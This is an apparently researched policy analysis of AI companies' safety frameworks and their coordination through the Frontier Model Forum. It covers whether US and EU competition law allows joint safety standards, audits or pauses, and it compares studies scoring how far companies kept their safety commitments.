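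Supplementation means lending the company expertise or staff that it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's own team to run. This can greatly improve the test, but the specialist is usually not asked to judge the company's claims. If a company reports only that it "worked with external experts", readers can't tell whether anyone checked its conclusions.

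The report recommends conditions for a good assessment: rigorous methods, relevant expertise, suitable access and the ability to keep sensitive material secure. It leaves most of the details to developers, who choose when to bring assessors in and how deep the work should go, and who should share "only the minimum information necessary". The report sets no minimum period for testing and gives assessors no right to publish what they find. It even allows a company's own employees to carry out open-ended "third-party" assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original work, although few readers would expect the term to include employees.

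The Forum stressed that its report described practices that members used or had considered "rather than prescribed standards", and that members often differed in their aims and approaches. The report also excluded auditing and regulatory compliance, so signatories of the 2026 accord cannot simply take their definition of an audit from it. The part on confirmation comes closest to what the accord's external auditors should do, but if the signatories borrow only that part, an auditor could complete the whole audit by reviewing documents.

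### How members' frameworks compare with the others

By December 2025, METR had compared all twelve frameworks, including updated versions, and recorded which of nine common elements each contained. Six of the companies belong to the Forum and six do not. Sorting METR's results by membership gives these totals:

| Element | Forum members (of 6) | Other companies (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
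| Security for model weights | 6 | 5 |
| Safeguards for deployment | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | 6 | 6 |
| Process for updating the framework | 6 | 6 |

Members' frameworks contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, and non-members' frameworks contain 36. METR's choice of elements probably exaggerates this difference, so it is weaker evidence of the Forum's influence than it looks. In its original study, in August 2024, METR looked for what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. All three are members, so they were bound to do well on a list derived from their own documents. The remaining members' frameworks still contain 26 of a possible 27 elements.

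G42 has all nine without being a member. Magic has seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. Companies outside the Forum could evidently find the usual structure, but some chose not to follow it. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and Nvidia's includes large-scale discrimination among its risks. METR found that both frameworks emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophes. It also found that Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

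The two groups differ most on drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. A developer might wrongly conclude that a model is safe because its testers wrote poor prompts or gave it too few tools, so members commit to testing in ways that avoid this. The Forum's November 2024 list of components does not mention the practice, so it cannot easily explain the difference. Private discussions between members might explain it, and members may also have had more experience of testing powerful models.

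METR is another possible source of the similarities. It publishes example frameworks on its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page, where it also links to the Forum's list of components and offers to help companies that are considering a framework. Two companies could have started from the same METR draft without ever speaking to each other. Since 2025, the law has also made frameworks more alike. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and explain how they set thresholds, and signatories of the EU's code of practice must define measurable levels of risk. Similarities that first appear in versions published since then may have nothing to do with the Forum.

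No company cites the Forum in the passages on capability thresholds and biological weapons that METR quotes. This is only weak evidence against influence, because a company has little reason to cite its trade association in a policy. The Forum's work has reached readers outside its membership. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) cites it to explain how frameworks operate.

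Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories have not published a safety framework that METR counts. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI have published no framework. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on devices. None of the eight belongs to the Forum, whose admission criteria may have given members an extra reason to publish.

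### The degree of coordination

The November 2024 brief is the clearest evidence of coordination. In it, six competitors jointly described how to structure the safety framework that each had promised to publish, and matched their description to the promise paragraph by paragraph. This is degree three, agreement on what a promise means. The agreement was modest, because the brief was public, left other approaches open and took most of its content from the promise itself.

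The documents do not reach degree four. No member committed to adopting the five components, and governments set the deadline. Members kept different baselines for biological risk, and Amazon's framework lacks the conditions for halting development that the other five members' frameworks include. For companies outside the Forum, the Seoul text and METR's published work are enough to explain the resemblance, so parallel conduct is the simplest explanation.

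The Frontier Model Forum would like companies to harmonise their safety practices further. It held an event on "harmonizing frameworks and approaches" during the Paris summit. When it introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it argued that harmonised practice would set clear expectations and let outsiders compare companies' safety claims. The aims of its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* include standardised evaluation protocols and reporting requirements. That April, however, the Forum still saw "significant variation" in how companies put their frameworks into practice.

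## What competition law permits

Harmonising safety practices means agreeing with competitors, and such agreements are suspect under competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) even when their purpose is good. A company that decides alone how to keep its promise to a government runs almost no risk under these rules, but it may break the law if it settles the question with its rivals. It can't defend itself simply by pointing out that the government wanted the promise.

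### When an agreement is illegal

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether each one harms competition more than it helps. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, are illegal "per se", so courts will not consider arguments about their benefits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both act against illegal agreements, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

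An agreement can restrain competition without involving prices, because companies also compete on quality and speed. If two developers agreed that neither would test a new model for more than two weeks, customers who wanted a better-tested model could not get one from either. If they agreed to test for at least six months, customers would wait longer for both products. The law can therefore apply to an agreement that raises safety as well as one that lowers it.

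In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only approval in the form Congress had laid down could do so. The same reasoning applies to the 2026 accord, despite the administration's part in it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was one of the officials who agreed the December deadlines. An FTC case over those dates is therefore unlikely, but a customer could still sue.

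Companies cannot justify an agreement that restricts competition just by arguing that competition is dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. Companies can still argue that a shared safety standard improves competition, for instance by letting customers compare products.

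### How courts tell agreement from parallel conduct

Section 1 does not cover parallel conduct without an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories, and customers sued, arguing that the companies must have agreed to do so. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint because each company had an obvious reason of its own to stay out. Plaintiffs have to state facts that suggest an agreement, not just behaviour consistent with one. They usually have to do this before they can demand internal emails and minutes, so the first test of a case depends largely on public evidence.

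Lawyers call the extra evidence "plus factors". Courts look for conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, for communication between the companies, and for a sudden, complicated change that they all make at once with no apparent reason other than an agreement. The agreement doesn't have to be express. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor took part knowing that the plan required the others to do so too.

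If all six signatories of the accord hire auditors in the last week of December, the shared deadline explains the timing. It would be harder to explain if all six told their auditors to look only at cyberattacks and finish in ten days, especially if some had commissioned much broader reviews before.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of their products. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that slower improvement reduces the value of paid subscriptions. They rely mainly on a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and on favourable replies the other companies' leaders posted the same day.

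The plaintiffs, who have no leaked documents, allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

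This is more evidence than the customers had in *Twombly*, because the companies spoke to each other and confirmed some joint work. But a company can praise an essay about slowing down without agreeing to do so, and the joint work may have concerned testing or security. Penalising a company for raising a legal question would also be perverse, since careful companies raise more of them.

### Partial protection for standards and petitions

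Congress has given some joint work lighter treatment. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC faces only actual damages rather than triple damages. In 2004 Congress extended this treatment to organisations that develop standards, provided that their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies taking part. The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to qualify in its present form because only its members' representatives sit on its board. It might have a better claim as a joint research venture, at least for its work on test methods.

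Competitors may also lobby together. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies from jointly seeking government action, even if they hope to hurt a rival. If the six signatories asked the White House to define an external audit in a certain way, this doctrine would probably protect the request, but it would not cover a private agreement among them on the definition to use in the meantime.

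The protection is also weaker when companies try to influence a private body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a fire-safety code that a private association wrote and many state and local governments routinely adopted as law. The steel companies recruited people to join the association and vote against plastic, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court held that *Noerr* did not shield them, because companies with an economic interest had made the decision and no public official was answerable for it. An AI forum whose standards later become law would be in much the same position as the association.

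### American car makers and smog, 1969

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American car makers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The companies had been working together on pollution since 1953, when Los Angeles officials were pressing them to address smog. They presented their collaboration as a public service. In 1955 they agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties, so that all of them could use any company's breakthrough.

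The department alleged that this cooperation had removed the incentive to be first. According to its complaint, the companies agreed to install new equipment only on a date they had all accepted, and not to bid against each other for outsiders' patents. One of its examples of delay was crankcase ventilation, a fairly simple device that feeds leaking engine gases back into the engine to be burnt. The department alleged that the companies could have fitted it to cars across the country for the 1962 model year, and that some had been willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963.

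In another example, the car makers allegedly agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which triggered a legal requirement for exhaust controls on the 1966 models. The car makers then found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

No court ruled on these allegations, because the companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, prohibited them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. It also ended the 1955 agreement, required them to license the patents to outsiders, and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information and their joint statements to the agencies that set emission standards.

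The decree left each company free to do its own research and to publish what it learned. An AI forum can likewise circulate a new safeguard, but its members take a serious risk if they agree on when each will adopt it. They should also be careful about jointly telling a government what is technically feasible, since an official who hears one answer from six rivals can't tell whether one of them could do better. This was the central problem in the California episode, and only suppliers from outside the association exposed it. Outside suppliers of AI safeguards might do the same if they can get access to the models.

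### German car makers and the legal minimum, 2021

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for taking part in a cartel with Daimler, which avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. All three companies admitted their part and settled. The decision rests on Article 101 of the EU treaty, which covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Companies can therefore break the rule without promising each other anything, if they reveal enough of their plans to remove uncertainty about what each will do.

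The case concerned diesel cars, which can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust stream. More AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies held regular technical meetings, and between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the sizes of their tanks, the distance a car should cover between refills, and how much AdBlue they expected it to use. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

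The Commission fined the carmakers solely for restricting technical development. It had never punished a cartel on that ground alone, so it reduced the fines by a fifth. It did not accuse the carmakers of fixing prices, and the infringement did not depend on their cars breaking emission limits. The Commission also told them it had no concerns about their standardising the AdBlue filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid and jointly developing a software platform for dosing it.

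This is the most useful of the three cases for an AI forum, because the Commission distinguished between kinds of technical cooperation within a single set of meetings. Cooperation on the filler neck resembles agreeing on a common format for reporting jailbreaks, which helps everyone and leaves each company free to do more. Cooperation on tank size resembles a shared understanding that nobody will give auditors more than two weeks. An agreed minimum is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one if members also let each other know that they will do no more. In a small group that meets regularly, they may need to say very little to convey this.

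### Four car makers and California, 2019–20

The third case involved a voluntary deal with a government. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a framework with California's air regulator to cut their new cars' greenhouse gas emissions by 3.7% a year from 2022 to 2026. The first Trump administration was preparing much weaker national rules. On 28 August the Justice Department told the four companies in a letter that it was concerned they might have broken antitrust law by agreeing among themselves.

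The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action or publicly explaining why. Its antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, had defended the inquiry by arguing that a good purpose does not excuse collusion, which is legally correct. But John Elias, a career lawyer in the department, told a House committee in June 2020 that its political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter.

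The closure sets no precedent and does not imply approval of such deals. The legal question was whether each company had made its own bargain with California or the four had first agreed with one another. California later signed separate agreements with each company and with Volvo, which makes it easier to argue that each had made its own bargain. A state can also shield private conduct from federal antitrust law by adopting a clear policy and actively supervising the conduct. The White House has no equivalent power, as the *Socony* case showed.

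The 2026 accord looks worse on this point because rivals circulated the draft among themselves and signed one text, but its terms carry little antitrust risk because they don't stop any company from doing more than the others. The risk will come when the signatories start writing standards together. The California inquiry also shows that an administration that dislikes a voluntary promise can use antitrust law against the companies that made it, so a forum that plans to work for many years can't assume that the officials who welcomed its work will still be in office.

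### What a forum could settle under the accord

Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to AI safety, so the positions below are inferences from the older cases.

| What the members might settle | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| A published method for scoring test results | Low risk if members may also use other methods |
| What makes an auditor independent | Rule of reason; riskier if the definition shuts out capable auditors |
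| A minimum length for an audit | Rule of reason; easier to defend if members may exceed it |
| A maximum length for an audit | High risk, because it stops members competing to be more thorough |
| A joint request that government define an audit | Mostly protected as petitioning |
| A joint pause in releasing new models | Possibly illegal per se |

Agreeing on what a promise means (degree three on the five-degree scale) can be lawful if the members publish the result and remain free to go further. Agreeing on a minimum or a date (degree four) needs much more care. If the members also punish those who fall short (degree five), they could face a further accusation of organising a boycott.

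The last row of the table has received the most attention. Felstead warned in a March 2026 Lawfare article that a court might regard a coordinated pause as a limit on output, and that the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is lower if each developer decides for itself whether to stop than if a contract obliges all of them to.

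### Withdrawn guidelines and the 2026 inquiry

For 24 years companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two federal agencies issued in 2000. Under the guidelines' "safety zones", the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members held no more than 20% of the market, or a research venture that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. The Forum's six members would have had trouble fitting into either zone, but the guidelines also explained how officials would weigh a collaboration outside them.

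The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that her colleagues had offered no replacement. The agencies kept a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, considers too narrow for AI. The statement deals with technical details such as attackers' internet addresses, whereas the Forum's members also share jailbreaks.

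In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance (Justice Department, 2026, docket ATR-2026-0001). They invited comments by 24 April and listed algorithmic pricing and the sharing of information and data among the subjects that might need guidance. Some respondents wrote about AI safety. In a submission dated 21 May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a "safe harbor" (conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge) covering safety as well as security. It endorsed limits that Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, had proposed in his own submission. Under those limits, the safe harbor would exclude agreements on price, output, wages or customers, and any exchange of sensitive information that the collaboration did not need.

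### Whether legal fear blocks safety work

The International Center for Law & Economics argued in its submission that the worst damage from antitrust concerns is invisible, because companies abandon collaborations before they begin. It cited the 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that they had already released. Antitrust concerns may have discouraged them from testing unreleased models, which would be more useful because a developer could fix any problems its rival found before releasing the model. Lawfare also argues that the prospect of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating even where cooperation would be legal.

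The argument that antitrust law discourages cooperation on AI safety is plausible but hard to prove. A company has strong commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from its closest competitor, and might do so even without antitrust law. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination in 2023, which suggests that its lawyers saw a real problem. Since then, however, the Forum's members have signed an information-sharing agreement and published a common jailbreak scale without any exemption. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* complains that American companies are not working together to stop others from distilling their models, but at least OpenAI was already doing so through the Forum. Legal uncertainty may have made such work slower and narrower, but it has not prevented it.

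Companies already have an easier option than an exemption. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs, but it would be useful evidence of good faith, and the department would have to examine a specific proposal instead of safety cooperation in general.

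### The proposed exemption

Congress has considered going further by giving AI developers an antitrust exemption. Representative Bob Latta proposed one in June 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). On 23 July, members of both parties introduced a separate bill in both chambers (American Institute of Physics, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026).

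The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would exempt two activities from competition law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about specified AI security risks, which include help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over a system. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would not need permission for this, but they would first have to describe the risk and the planned restriction to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

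A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action had any other purpose. A developer that joined a three-month pause partly to catch up with the leader would fail this test if evidence of that motive came out. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

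The Senate bill gives companies more room than Latta's version, though. Latta's bill would have exempted exchanges of information to coordinate a delay, while Schiff and Banks expressly exempt the agreement to delay. Latta also required notice to the FTC as well, and would have removed the protection if either agency determined that the companies were engaging unreasonably in anticompetitive acts. The Senate bill drops the FTC's role and that ground for removing protection. Its explicit ban on price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts applies to the clause on exchanging information but not to the clause on delays, so a court would have to rely on the purpose test to keep those practices out of an agreed delay.

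The bill also seems unlikely to help with most of what the accord requires. For example, a common definition of an external audit is not a delay, and it is not obviously an exchange of information about a risk. The bill would be more useful for testing unreleased models, because "assistance" includes software, data and staff.

Critics think any exemption would shelter a cartel. The companies that want one lead the market and would gain if slower development kept rivals from overtaking them. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, although he called this a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was describing the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.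 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse".

Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and few wanted Congress to intervene, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another preferred that government regulate the developers directly. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its contributors do not represent the whole profession.

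The 1969 case supports the critics, since the car makers also described their cooperation as a public service. But it does not show that every joint delay is a fraud. If several developers found that their next models could escape their control, most people would want them to stop together, but under present law their lawyers might reasonably tell them not to agree to a pause. Guidance could settle most of the smaller questions about audits and tests, but only Congress could reliably protect a pause from private lawsuits.

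The bill would require the Justice Department to withhold the companies' notices from the public, even from people who requested them under freedom of information law. Secrecy may be necessary when a notice describes an unpatched weakness. But if three developers held back their models in the same month, customers and journalists would have no way to find out that the companies had agreed to do so and had notified the government in advance.

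## How far companies have kept their commitments, and what follows a breach

Three studies have examined in detail what AI companies do about safety, and all three rely mainly on what the companies publish about themselves. The studies measured different things, so their results for the same company can differ widely. OpenAI scored 83% in one and 33% in another, while a panel of experts gave it about a C in the third. None of the studies could directly establish whether companies had kept their commitments.

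### Evidence on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the 2023 commitments into thirty indicators and wrote a test for each. To pass the test for the promise to reward outsiders who find weaknesses, for example, a company needed a bounty, contest or prize that was open to outsiders and covered its main AI model. Companies received one point for passing a test and none for failing it.

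The team judged each company only on documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. It ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence. But citing a measure did not guarantee credit for it. Salesforce cited its bug bounty and received no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 out of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the team suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

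| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 92% | Companies that make no images or audio got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum; two shared non-public information with government |
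| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Society's challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reports from outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the top and bottom rows as evidence that companies keep their commitments inconsistently. The top figure is inflated because Anthropic and others received full marks for watermarking content they do not produce, though the average among the eight companies that do make images or audio was still 84%. The bottom figure, 23% for security, includes full marks for Palantir, which the team gave by default because it did not consider Palantir a frontier developer. The study's abstract instead gives 17%, the result if Palantir scores zero, but security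 ranks last either way.

OpenAI's result on security shows how the scoring works. The commitment has three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and access limited to staff who need the weights. OpenAI met the first by describing research environments designed to protect its weights, and the third by describing AccessManager, a service that controls which staff can reach sensitive resources, including weights. The team found no evidence of an insider threat programme, so OpenAI scored two out of three, or 67%. Anthropic also scored 67%, but by meeting the first two indicators. It had mentioned an insider risk programme without specifying that it restricted access to the weights.

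The scoring of the forum promise was more generous. Largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, its members earned one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The Forum did not announce its information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the cut-off, so the points reflect its purpose more than any proven exchange. Without these points, the six members would still have the six highest totals.

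A harder problem is that a commitment counts as unmet in these scores when a company discloses nothing about it. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its weights well may have good reason not to explain how. Meta's zero on security is especially difficult to interpret because the commitment covers only unreleased weights, and the team scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could download.

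Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it. They reply that companies made these promises in public and claim to support transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. They add that companies could probably disclose more without harm, because each security indicator had been publicly met by at least one company. This is a good answer when the question is whether a programme exists, since a thief learns very little from confirmation that a company looks for insider threats. It is weaker when the question is how well the programme works, which a company can hardly prove in public without helping attackers. A company that scores zero on security has given outsiders no reason to believe it kept its promise, though it may have done so.

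### Why the best safety framework scored only 34%

The frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit received much lower marks, on a much harder test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. Anthropic's framework scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI's with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest with 8%.

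The standard is deliberately aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, and some criteria require things that no AI company has yet done. One is a risk tolerance that combines the severity of an outcome with the highest probability of it that the company will accept. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition is unusually concrete, but the framework does not specify what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept, so it scored 10% on this criterion.

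Companies also lost marks if their frameworks said they "may" require a safeguard rather than that they will, because an outsider can't hold a company to a possibility. The assessors gave no credit for good practice described elsewhere, such as in the report that accompanies a new model, so a company could test its models carefully and still score badly.

These choices explain only part of the low scores. If one company adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had already written for each criterion, it would score 54%. The gap between such a company and the median is widest in governance, where it would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could appoint a senior risk officer or set up an internal audit without any scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

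Two of the detailed results bear on the 2026 accord. G42 already promises annual external audits of whether it follows its framework, and it scored 90% for external audit, so such a promise is feasible. (The assessors disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.) But all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, so an auditor hired under the accord might do thorough work and still be unable to publish it.

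Stelling and colleagues took every framework at face value and checked whether a commitment was present without judging how good it was. A company can therefore earn marks for a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to grading what companies do. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an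 A is worth 4.0.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The panel can use news reports to consider events that a company would never put in its own policy. xAI received a failing grade for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images, including of minors. The index's breadth also makes it a poor measure of compliance, because many of its indicators do not measure whether companies kept promises to governments. For example, a company could keep every commitment it had signed and still lose marks for its military work or for not endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the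 development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

The grades also depend heavily on judgement. The experts decided how much each indicator counted, and not all of them graded every area. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies report, and it left out the protection of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. Wang and colleagues gave companies a zero in the same situation, and neither approach shows which companies' weights are secure.

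### Why the results differ

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | Safety framework (65 criteria) | AI Safety Index (June 2026; A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
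| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

The first column of scores measures disclosure, the second the wording of each company's framework, and the third expert opinion of conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic lead all three, but the order of the other companies varies. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, although Google did better in the other two studies. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes possible disasters in more detail and commits the company more firmly to monitoring models after release, whereas Google's relies more on discretionary phrases. The index scores also reflect Google's stronger testing and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

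xAI's conduct differs most clearly from its documents. Its framework scored 75% for telling the public about risks. But in July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4's scores on tests of hacking ability also exceeded thresholds that xAI had set in a draft of its framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published in August.

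Someone who read only the final version of xAI's framework would find nothing that Grok 4 had breached. Google DeepMind has also loosened its framework. An earlier version set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The next version changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to check. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had learned something or wanted looser limits.

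### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

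Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trials finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It also doubted that one company could build the safeguards needed at the highest levels, citing the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

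The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop most state attackers.

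In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months, it will publish a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them. If it decides to proceed largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. It also says it will delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

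According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. That explanation is honest, but the commitment was supposed to hold despite competition.

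Williams and Freund were more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, although they too disliked the change at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their policies without disclosing more. A report that admits to high risk while justifying a release is easy to ignore, whereas a pause would have been a believable warning because it was costly.

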